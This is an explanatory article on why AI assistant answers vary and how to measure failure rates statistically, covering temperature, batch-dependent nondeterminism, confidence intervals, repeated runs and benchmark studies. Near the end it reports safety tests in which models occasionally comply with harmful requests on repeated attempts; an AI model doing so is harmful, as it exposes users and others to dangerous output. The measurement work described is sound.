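# Measuring output variance and prompt sensitivity in evaluations of AI assistant answers

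## Why an assistant's answers vary and what counts as its failure rate

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. The same assistant can answer the same question differently at different times, which researchers call output variance. Its answer can also change when the question is reworded without changing the meaning, which is usually called prompt sensitivity. Because of both, one correct answer is weak evidence that the next will be correct, and nobody can tell from one wrong answer how often users will encounter the error.

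### Sampling and temperature

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. These pieces, called tokens, range in English from a single character to a whole word. OpenAI's programming guide *Advanced usage* gives an average of about three quarters of a word per token. Given all the text so far, the model scores each token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A 300-word answer takes about 400 such draws.

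Temperature is a number, T, that controls how random the draw is. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose that at temperature 1 three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. At temperature 0.5 the same scores give about 78%, 20% and 2%, and at temperature 2 about 47%, 33% and 19%. At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token each time, which is called greedy decoding. Many systems also discard the least likely tokens before drawing one.

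The usual reason for building randomness into an assistant, given in ICLR Blogposts' *Dissecting Non-Determinism in Large Language Models*, is that text made only of the most probable continuations tends to be bland or to fall into loops, because each repetition of a phrase makes another more likely. Moderate randomness does not necessarily reduce accuracy. On a 100-question exam, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now long out of date, scored about the same at every temperature from 0 to 1 and got markedly worse only above 1.

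Testers who wanted repeatable answers used to set the temperature to zero. Many current models do not allow this, so testers get randomly sampled answers. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the temperature setting from any request in which the model reasons before it answers, and GPT-6 Astra has no mode without reasoning. Anthropic returns an error when a developer sets any temperature other than the default on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and its *Claude Platform release notes* warn that code that sets a temperature can also fail on Claude Haiku 5.5.

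### Why answers can differ at temperature zero

Even where the temperature setting exists, it does not guarantee identical answers, because of how computers add numbers. Anthropic's *Method* page on the setting states that results at 0.0 "will not be fully deterministic".

A computer stores only a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest. With three digits, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1,250. The result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions because each order rounds at different points. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, gives an example in which eight numbers that should sum to zero produced 102 different totals when shuffled and added 10,000 times.

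A language model performs an enormous number of such sums for every token. For efficiency, a server processes many users' requests in one batch. When the batch is small, the software may split a long sum among several processor cores and combine the partial results at the end. A large batch has enough sums to keep every core busy without splitting them. The order of addition therefore depends on the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment. This changes the token scores very slightly, usually with no effect. But when the two leading tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and greedy decoding then picks the other one. From then on, the model computes every token from a different text, so the two answers can become very different.

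In tests by Thinking Machines Lab, the results of a matrix multiplication changed only when the batch size changed. The same multiplication, run 1,000 times on one graphics processor (GPU), gave exactly the same result each time. Engineers had often blamed processor cores that finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive, but the lab showed that this does not happen in ordinary use of a language model.

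The lab then sent Qwen3-235B, a large model with publicly downloadable weights, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City. When the lab replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. The lab counted distinct texts but did not grade them, so the experiment does not show whether any answer was wrong.

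Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the accuracy of four small open models using greedy decoding on twelve set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. In one near-tie, the more probable token depended on the set-up. On one set-up "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and on another "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point. Scores varied most for a reasoning model, meaning one that writes out long working before its answer, on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the twelve set-ups was 9.15 percentage points. A standard deviation of that size over twelve runs is possible only if the best and worst set-ups differed by at least six of the 30 problems, or 20 percentage points, though some later papers cite the figure as though accuracy had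 moved by nine points at most.

That was the extreme case, though. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a few changed answers move the score a lot. On MATH500, a larger set of mathematics problems, no model's standard deviation exceeded 1.6 points, and the two models without long reasoning stayed below 2 points even on AIME. The models Yuan and colleagues tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading assistants have. For the same reasoning model on MATH500, the text of over 90% of its answers diverged somewhere between set-ups, yet the standard deviation of its accuracy was about one point. When the researchers used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit format, only 2.2% of the answers diverged, but the computation took twice the memory and time.

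People who run open models on their own machines can now use deterministic serving, in which the same request always gets the same answer. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, offers it as an optional setting on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. In November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page still marked the feature as beta and warned that it might be slower. In Thinking Machines Lab's own speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with deterministic serving. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in a second open-source system. These methods give identical results on one type of GPU but not necessarily across types. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes to fix this by confining all arithmetic to one standardized operation.

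Users of the big commercial services have no comparable guarantee. OpenAI has offered a "seed", a number that fixes the random draws, but promises only "(mostly) deterministic" output with it. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that answers can differ even when the seed and the reported system configuration are the same. A deterministic server with a fixed seed would repeat a single draw. This is very useful for debugging, but asking the question a hundred times would then yield only one observation, and the chance that another draw would have been wrong would remain unknown.

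### What else changes the answer

In everyday use, the text that reaches the model also varies. Users phrase the same request differently, and the text often varies in ways they cannot see. Answers can depend on phrasing, on formatting such as brackets and capital letters, and on where the relevant fact appears in a long document.

The user's message is also only part of the input. Companies and app developers add instructions before it, and users can save standing preferences. Two colleagues who type the same sentence into the same assistant may therefore submit different inputs. OpenAI cautions that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive than its predecessors to instructions in files it has access to, and strongly recommends that developers check those files. The input also includes earlier turns of the conversation, so careful testers start a new conversation for every attempt. If the assistant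 searches the web, the pages it finds depend on the day and the account. In October 2026, for example, Anthropic extended the controls that let an organization's administrators decide which sites its tools may reach.

Finally, the model itself changes. Between September 22 and November 9, 2026, Anthropic released five new Claude models, all under new names. On October 7, OpenAI updated "chat-latest", a label developers can call to reach the newest model in ChatGPT, so a program that called it before and after that date reached different models under the same name. A test result therefore needs a date, and detecting such a change from the outside requires repeated testing over time.

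*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats several of these sources as separate parts of the total variation in a score, each to be measured on its own. It adds another source, the judge, which is the person or model that marks the answers. Changing the judge can change the score even if the answers stay the same.

### Failure chance and failure rate

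To measure how often an assistant is wrong, a tester must first fix the question, the conditions, and the standard for a wrong answer. The conditions include the model version, the settings, the hidden instructions, and the available tools. For a question q, the failure chance p(q) is the probability that an answer given under those conditions is wrong by that standard. For example, a tester who accepts only "Queens" as Feynman's birthplace would mark "New York City" wrong, but a more lenient tester would accept it.

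The failure rate belongs to a whole population of questions, for example everything that customers asked a bank's assistant last month. If w(q) is the share of the population that question q makes up, the failure rate is

F = Σ_q w(q) p(q),

the average failure chance, in which common questions count for more than rare ones. With another population the number changes, even if the assistant does not. Statisticians call the exact number that a study sets out to estimate its estimand, or target quantity. Messing notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a 2026 report, treats accuracy on the fixed questions of a benchmark and accuracy on the wider range of questions they stand for as two separate target quantities. A test can measure the first very precisely and leave the second in doubt.

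A failure rate also doesn't show how errors are spread across questions. Two assistants could each have a failure rate of 10% on a population of 100 equally common questions. The first might always get the same 10 questions wrong and the other 90 right, while the second might have a 10% chance of failing on each question. If a tester asks the first assistant any question twice, the answers will be both right or both wrong. With the second assistant, one answer will be right and the other wrong 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

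The first assistant makes stable errors, which are wrong answers it gives every time, so p(q) = 1. For example, it might always say that the local swimming pool closes at six on Sundays, because it relies on an old timetable, when the pool now closes at four. The second assistant makes intermittent errors, where p(q) lies between 0 and 1. When asked to scale a recipe for four people up to seven, it might leave salt off the list in one attempt out of ten. The two kinds of error can be hard to tell apart in practice. If an assistant gets a question wrong 99 times in 100, its error is intermittent by definition, but ten attempts in a row will all be wrong about 90% of the time.

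Changing the settings can also move an error from one class to the other. Suppose a one-token answer is right 55% of the time and wrong 45% of the time at the temperature people actually use. At temperature zero, the tester would see the right answer every time (barring near-ties in the arithmetic) and record no error, while users would still get the wrong answer in almost half of their attempts. If the percentages were reversed, the same test would show a stable error. Messing makes the general point that temperature zero hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. A failure rate measured at temperature zero is therefore a poor estimate of the rate users experience at another setting.

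Testers look for errors in four main ways. Repeated sampling asks the identical question several times in fresh conversations. It shows how much the answers vary and, if the tester knows the right answer, gives an estimate of the chance of failure on that question. Prompt variation changes the wording or format of a request in ways that should leave the correct answer unchanged, and so measures how far the result depends on phrasing and format. In a spot check, the tester hand-picks a small set of questions. This can show that a certain error occurs, but the share of wrong answers is not an estimate of the failure rate, because the questions are not a random sample from real use. In an audit, the tester states in advance what the test is meant to establish and chooses the questions, grading and analysis for that purpose. The aim is usually to estimate how often the assistant is wrong over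 a named population of questions, and how uncertain that estimate is.

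## What a given number of tests can show in theory

Suppose a tester draws questions at random from the population of interest, puts each one to the assistant in a fresh conversation, and grades every answer correctly. If the failure rate is p, each test has a chance of 1 − p of passing. The tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances in another, so these chances multiply and all n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore

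1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an assistant fails 2% of the time, its chance of passing 30 tests in a row is (0.98)^30, or about 55%, so the tester has only about a 45% chance of seeing a failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing one, the tester needs (0.98)^n to be at most 0.05. This means n must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148.3, so the tester needs 149 tests.

| Failure rate | Chance that 30 tests show a failure | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing one |
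|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | 29 |
| 5% | 79% | 59 |
| 2% | 45% | 149 |
| 1% | 26% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 3% | 2,995 |

Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the number of tests, so random testing is an expensive way to look for very rare failures.

The same formula holds when a tester asks the assistant one question n times, but p is then the chance of failure on that question alone. Thirty correct answers about the opening hours of one swimming pool provide hardly any evidence about the assistant's answers to other questions. In a spot check, p is the failure rate among the kind of questions the tester picks, not the rate in real use.

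### When every test passes

A tester who sees no failures can use the formula in reverse to find which failure rates would make such a clean result unlikely. The conventional cut-off is 5%, so the tester solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

If n independent tests produce no failures, the upper 95% confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation called the rule of three. The bound is about 1% after 300 tests without a failure (0.99% exactly) and about 10% after 30 (9.5% exactly).

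The bound means that if the true failure rate were 1% or more, all 300 tests would pass at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the rate is below 1% with 95% probability, because that probability also depends on how plausible each rate was before the tests. The bound is also not an estimate of the failure rate, since even an assistant that never fails would get a 1% bound after 300 tests.

The rule is standard in drug safety, where trials often record no case of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975. Regulators also use 3/n to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a drug went on sale, which can make a side effect look more common than it is. The rule also applies to a subgroup if n is the number of tests in that subgroup. If only 30 of an assistant's 300 clean tests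 were about medicines, the bound for those questions is 10%.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask, when a trial reports no harm, how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. The same caution applies to grading. If the judge misses half of all wrong answers, 300 tests with no recorded failure give an upper bound of 2% on the failure rate instead of 1%.

### When a few tests fail

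When some tests fail, the tester can compute a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true failure rate in a stated share of repeated studies, usually 95%. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval extends the reasoning behind the rule of three to any number of failures. If x of n tests fail, the upper limit of the 95% interval is the failure rate at which x or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which x or more would.

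For one failure in 30 tests, the upper limit solves

(1 − p)^30 + 30p(1 − p)^29 = 0.025,

which gives 17.2%. The lower limit solves 1 − (1 − p)^30 = 0.025, which gives 0.08%. One failure in 30 is thus compatible with an assistant that fails once in a thousand answers and with one that fails once in six. For no failures in 30, the interval runs from 0 to 11.6%. This upper limit is higher than the 9.5% above because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on each side, while the rule of three allows all 5% on one side.

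Evaluators more often use the normal approximation, when they give any interval at all. If f is the observed share of failures, this interval is

f ± 1.96 √(f(1 − f)/n).

The formula comes from the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. When the expected number of failures is small, the possible results cluster at zero, one and two failures instead of forming a bell curve. The formula also computes its margin of error from the observed failures, so a sample that happens to contain few failures gets a misleadingly narrow interval. One failure in 30 gives an interval from −3.1% to 9.8%, although no failure rate can be negative. No failures gives an interval of zero width at 0%, which wrongly implies that the assistant is certain never to fail.

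These problems can arise often. With a true failure rate of 2% and 30 tests, the tester sees no failures 55% of the time and then reports an interval that excludes the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true rate only about 45% of the time. Coverage can remain well below 95% even with a larger sample. With a true rate of 1% and 300 tests, it is about 80%, partly because the interval ends just short of 1% when the tester sees only one failure.

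Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. At 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. The shortfall looks small because the simulated accuracies were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and the approximation works well in the middle of that range. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had recommended the approximation for evaluations with many questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept it for evaluations with thousands. They don't name a sample size at which it becomes safe. The example with 300 tests suggests why, since the expected number of failures matters at least as much as the number of questions. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, had concluded that the usual textbook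 rules for when the approximation is safe "cannot be trusted".

For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian alternative. The Wilson interval contains every rate p within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share, with the standard error computed from p rather than from the observed share. For one failure in 30 tests, it runs from 0.6% to 16.7%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that Wilson and Jeffreys gave the best balance of coverage and width on simulated pass/fail data. The exact interval is wider because it guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate is. The Wilson interval's coverage is close to 95% on average but falls below it at some rates. Someone who has to defend a claim that an assistant is safe may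 reasonably prefer the exact interval for its guarantee.

### Why repeats are not new questions

All these calculations assume that every test uses a new, randomly drawn question. Many testers instead ask each question several times and count all the answers. How much the extra answers add depends on whether the assistant gets a given question wrong every time or only sometimes.

Suppose again that two assistants have the same failure rate, this time 5%. Assistant A always fails on 5% of questions and never on the rest, while assistant B has a 5% chance of failing on every question. If a tester draws questions at random and asks each one once, either assistant has a 5% chance of getting each one wrong. The number of failures follows the same distribution in both cases, so no analysis of a single pass can tell A from B, however many questions it includes.

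Suppose the tester picks one question at random and asks it ten times. With A, the chance of exposing an error is 5%, because A fails only if the question is a bad one. With B, the chance is 1 − (0.95)^10, or about 40%. Asking ten different questions once each gives about a 40% chance with either assistant. If the tester collects 100 answers, asking ten questions ten times each exposes an error in A about 40% of the time, while asking 100 questions once each does so 99.4% of the time. With B, either plan exposes an error 99.4% of the time.

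Asking a random question k times is never more likely to find at least one failure than asking k new questions once each. The chance that all k repeats pass is the average of (1 − p(q))^k over the population. This function is convex in p(q), so its average is at least (1 − F)^k, the chance that k new questions all pass. The two chances are equal only when every question has the same failure chance, as with B.

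Repeating questions does distinguish the two assistants, though. After failing a question once, A will fail it again every time, while B will usually get it right. A tester could also ask 30 questions twice each, without waiting for a failure. The two grades for each question would always match for A, but the tester would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one mismatch for B.

### How repeats affect precision

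Most assistants fall somewhere between A and B. To place them, write the variance of a single graded answer (the square of its standard deviation) as a sum of two parts. For an answer scored 1 if wrong and 0 if right, the total variance is F(1 − F). By the law of total variance, this equals

Var(p(q)) + average of p(q)(1 − p(q)).

The between-question part, Var(p(q)), measures how much the failure chance differs from one question to another. The within-question part measures how much answers to the same question vary. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the between-question part divided by the total variance. ρ is 1 for A and 0 for B.

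*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should report ρ next to accuracy. It compares two hypothetical agents that both score 73%, one with ρ = 0.66 and the other with ρ = 0.30. Two attempts at the same question get different grades with probability 2(1 − ρ)F(1 − F). With F = 0.73, this happens on about 13% of questions for the more consistent agent and 28% for the other. A user would notice that difference, but the accuracy score doesn't show it.

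If a tester asks m random questions k times each, the variance of the estimated failure rate is

between/m + within/(mk).

Repeats shrink only the within-question part. The formula can also be written as

F(1 − F)/(mk) × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

The left-hand factor is the variance that mk independent answers would have. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, the number by which repetition multiplies that variance. Dividing mk by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

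The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimate over many repetitions of the study. With a failure rate of 5%, ρ = 0.6 and a budget of 1,000 answers, it depends heavily on how the tester divides the budget.

| Questions × repeats | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.7 |
| 500 × 2 | 1.6 | 625 | 0.9 |
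| 200 × 5 | 3.4 | 294 | 1.3 |
| 100 × 10 | 6.4 | 156 | 1.7 |
| 10 × 100 | 60.4 | 17 | 5.4 |

Mustahsan and colleagues give a short proof that, when every answer costs the same, asking new questions is always better than repeating old ones. If the total number of answers is fixed, within/(mk) is fixed too, and only between/m depends on how those answers are divided among the questions. The variance is therefore lowest when m is as large as possible.

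The gain from further repeats also shrinks quickly. With 100 questions in this example, the standard error is 2.2 points for one answer each, 1.7 for ten, and still 1.7 for infinitely many. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) expresses this limit as the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance, which is 1/ρ, or 1.67 here. The ρ of 0.6 used here is within the range of 0.59 to 0.95 that the paper reports for models tested on coding problems.

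Testers make a more serious mistake when they pool the repeats, computing the interval as though all mk answers were independent. In the 100 × 10 plan, pooling gives a margin of about ±1.4 points instead of the correct ±3.4, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about 56% of the time. Miller warns against pooling and advises averaging the answers to each question, then computing the standard error across those averages. Mustahsan and colleagues also warn against pooling, but the standard error they recommend for repeated runs divides by the total number of answers, which amounts to pooling.

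Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on 99 programming problems that 16 models each attempted five times. For conclusions about new problems of the same kind, the pooled interval was typically half as wide as it should have been. In their simulations, it contained the true value in only 60 to 72% of datasets.

Differently worded questions can overlap in what they test. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage is likely to get several questions about it wrong. When Miller accounted for this overlap in results from Anthropic models, the standard error tripled, making DROP about as precise as 1,000 independent questions. The standard error nearly doubled for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. For the same reason, ten rewordings of one request provide less information than ten separate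 requests.

On models that still permit it, lowering the temperature can remove the within-question variance without reducing the total. Miller shows this with a true/false example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The between-question variance is then 1/12 and the within-question variance 1/6. At temperature zero, the answer to each question is either always right or always wrong. The within-question variance disappears, but the between-question variance triples to 1/4, leaving the total unchanged. Repeating each question can then no longer reduce the variance, whereas at the original temperature it could have removed up to two thirds of it.

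### When repeats are worth buying

A tester who wants to know how consistent the assistant is needs repeated runs, because one answer per question cannot separate the two parts of the variance. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per question. On their benchmark, estimates of ρ from such a pilot on half the problems were off by about 0.1 on average when they checked them against the other half. Such an estimate is rough but good enough to decide whether more repeats would be worthwhile.

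The consistency of a model's answers across runs matters even to someone who only wants a score for a fixed list of questions. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, or 4,400 runs in all. If the five runs of every task have the same outcome, one run per task already gives the exact score. But a tester who has seen only one run per task cannot know this, and must report a wide interval in case the unseen runs differ. Cheng, Du and colleagues therefore run every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, for a total of 1,100 runs. If few of those pairs disagree, the interval can be narrower. Using recorded results from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, they compared this plan with 1,100 runs drawn at random from the whole set. Their plan gave narrower intervals on average for 15 of 16 model configurations,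 with a median reduction of 31%.

When the target is a fixed list of questions rather than a larger population, the between-question part drops out of the error and the variance is within/(mk). A bank, for example, might care only about the 100 questions in its official customer guide. In the example with ρ = 0.6, ten answers to each would measure the failure rate on those questions with a standard error of 0.4 points. The same 1,000 answers would measure the failure rate over everything customers ask with a standard error of 1.7 points. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* uses different calculations for performance on a benchmark's own questions and on the wider population, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first without differing significantly on the second.

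Repeats also help when comparing two assistants on the same questions. A question that is hard for one is often hard for the other, so subtracting their scores on each question cancels much of the between-question variation. The remaining variation is largely within-question, which repeats do reduce. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two typical models with accuracy near 50%, with one answer per problem and no pairing, a difference must reach about 11 points to be statistically significant. Pairing the scores by problem or averaging over repeats lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

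Finally, new questions may cost much more than new answers. A hard medical question needs a reference answer from a specialist, while another attempt by the assistant costs a few cents plus grading. If each new question costs c_q and each graded answer c_a, the lowest variance for a given budget comes from asking every question about

k = √((within/between) × (c_q/c_a))

times, a formula that Zhou and colleagues take from the theory of two-stage sampling. Suppose a question with its reference answer costs $20, a graded answer costs 20 cents, and ρ is again 0.6. The best k is about 8. With $2,000, the tester could ask 99 questions once, for a standard error of 2.2 points, or 92 questions eight times, for 1.8 points. Three repeats of 97 questions already give 1.9 points, so most of the benefit comes from the first two extra answers. If questions cost no more than answers, the best k falls to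 1 and the whole budget should go to new questions.

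## Experiments that ask the same question again

How much a tester learns by repeating a question depends on how an assistant's errors are spread, and only experiments can show that. In most of these experiments, researchers ask a model each question between five and a hundred times, each time in a new conversation. They count how often the result changes and check whether answers that change are more likely to be wrong.

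### Success at least once and success every time

Researchers summarize repeated attempts with two scores. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct, and pass^k is the chance that all k are correct. If an assistant gets a question right 90% of the time, its pass@4 on that question is 1 − (0.1)^4 = 99.99%, and its pass^4 is (0.9)^4 = 65.6%. Pass@k suits a programmer who can run four candidate programs and keep one that works, while pass^k suits a company whose assistant's answers go straight to customers.

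A benchmark score averages these chances over all questions, so it depends on how errors are distributed across them. An assistant that gets the same 90% of questions right on every attempt and always fails the rest scores 90% on both pass@4 and pass^4. The two scores differ only when the assistant gets some questions right on some attempts and wrong on others.

To estimate pass^k, testers usually make n attempts, a few more than k, and count the c correct ones. The estimate is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no error, C(c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If five of six attempts are correct, 5 of the 15 possible sets of four contain no error, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33%. Raising 5/6 to the fourth power would give 48%, but this shortcut overestimates pass^k on average.

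### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied these scores to tasks that look easy. The benchmark, from Google DeepMind and other Google teams, has 544 prompts, 316 of which include an image. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with a "seed" question and three variants that change the names, order or layout. A variant requires the same skill as its seed but can have a different answer, so it is more than a rewording.

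The researchers gave each prompt to 18 models six times, and the models had no access to tools. The top five models answered correctly on 96 to 98% of single attempts. They scored 100% on a measure called family pass@4 but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4.

Both family scores cover 16 attempts, four at each of the four prompts. Family pass@4 requires one success among the 16, so a model can pass while always failing three of the prompts. Family pass^4 requires all 16 attempts to be correct. Kelly and colleagues estimate it by multiplying the pass^4 scores of the four prompts. If the model gets three prompts right six times out of six and the fourth five times out of six, the family scores one third. If it gets even one prompt right three times or fewer, the family scores zero.

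The drop from 97% to 86% is much smaller than independent errors would have caused, so the models are less erratic than it may suggest. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, family pass^4 would be the single-attempt accuracy raised to the 16th power, which averages about 60% for the top five models.

| Model | Single attempt | Pass@4 | Pass^4 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4 if all attempts were independent |
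|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

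The real scores are higher because errors cluster. A second calculation, which Kelly and colleagues use as their baseline, takes each model's measured pass^4 and assumes independence only between the four prompts of a family, which gives (pass^4)^4. This averages about 83% for the top five models. Most of the clustering therefore comes from repeated failures on the same prompt, which account for the rise from 60% to 83%. Failures shared between related prompts account for only the last two or three points.

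A model that fails a prompt thus tends to fail it again but usually passes the other three in the same family. Among the top 12 models, 61 to 85% of the families with any failure had exactly one failing prompt. Kelly and colleagues estimate the intraclass correlation within families at 0.09 to 0.20. By the design-effect formula, four related prompts provide as much information as roughly 2.5 to 3 independent ones. For a tester looking for errors, trying a close variant is usually much more useful than repeating the same prompt.

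On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that the model failed all six times, and half from prompts that it failed only sometimes. The balance differs greatly between models. Judging from six attempts per prompt, the errors of GPT-6.2 Astra, the most accurate model in the study, are mostly stable. It fails 2.2% of single attempts, and the chance that four attempts at the same prompt all fail is about 2.1%. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance that, after one failure, three more attempts would all fail, which is more than 90%. This chance is between 59 and 68% for the other four leading models and about 52% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

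These figures also weaken one of the paper's conclusions. Kelly and colleagues argue that leading models rarely fail these tasks for lack of ability, since they score almost 100% on family pass@4. But a model can score that high and still never get some prompts right. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass@4 on individual prompts implies that it consistently fails the equivalent of about 11 of the 544.

These scores don't measure how often models fail ordinary easy questions, because the team selected for questions that models got wrong. It kept a seed only if at least one of five calibration models failed it at least once in four attempts, and kept a variant only if at least one model in a panel of seven failed it. Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the team had finished writing prompts, so nobody wrote the prompts to defeat those models. But the team did use answers from models in the study to make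 the final selection, both in its quality review and in deciding which variant to drop when it cut each family from five prompts to four. If the review had not flagged a variant, the team dropped a redundant one that models usually got right.

The questions aren't trivial for people either. Four people tried each seed without tools, and the team kept only the seeds that at least three of them solved. Even on those seeds, individuals averaged 90.8% accuracy, which is below the leading models' single-attempt accuracy on the whole benchmark.

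The results also depend on settings and on what counts as a failure. When Gemini 4 Carbon used high instead of low reasoning effort, its family pass^4 rose from 63.1 to 80.5%. Most of the gain came from mathematical and rule-following tasks, where the score rose from 55.1 to 97.5%. On tasks that depend on seeing an image correctly, it rose only from 66.8 to 69.9%. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures, and Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time. Its family score would rise from 63.0 to 67.4% if refusals and answers cut off at the length limit were counted as correct.

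### Repeated runs of agents

Agents are models that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a customer database. A small difference early in a run can change the steps that follow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 191 tasks. Of these, 165 came from GAIA, a general assistant benchmark, and 26 from τ-bench, in which the agent serves a simulated airline customer. τ-bench originally had 50 airline tasks, but the study excluded 24 in which earlier researchers had found errors.

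If p is the share of an agent's runs that succeed on a task, Rabanser and colleagues define the agent's consistency on that task as

(2p − 1)².

The consistency score is 1 for five successes out of five, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three. Average consistency across tasks was low for every model, and newer models were not reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. The researchers also combined consistency with other measures, such as robustness to rewording, into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose substantially.

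Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and therefore vary more between runs. Another possible explanation is the formula, which also gives a score of 1 to an agent that fails a task five times out of five. A weak model can therefore score high on consistency by reliably failing the hard tasks, so the score is informative only alongside accuracy.

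The researchers set the temperature to zero for models that supported this and used default settings for reasoning models. They acknowledge that this may overstate the reliability of agents run at normal temperatures. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, were released in April or May 2026 and have since been overtaken, so the results may not describe current agents well.

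Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by members of the same group, explains that operators can fix the tasks or give them to people if an agent always fails on the same identifiable ones, but not if it fails on different tasks each time. The comment therefore urges NIST to treat repeated runs as a basic requirement of evaluation instead of an optional setting.

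### Repeated safety prompts

A model can also fail a safety test intermittently, for example by refusing a harmful request on most attempts but complying on a few. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, ran 90 prompts from a safety benchmark 100 times each on each of four models at temperature zero. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o and three smaller open models.

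With three attempts per prompt, two of the open models looked almost equally safe. GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma-3N-E4B scored 0.978. With 100 attempts, GPT-OSS-20B failed 7.8% of the time and Gemma 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that testing with few repeats can substantially understate the risk.

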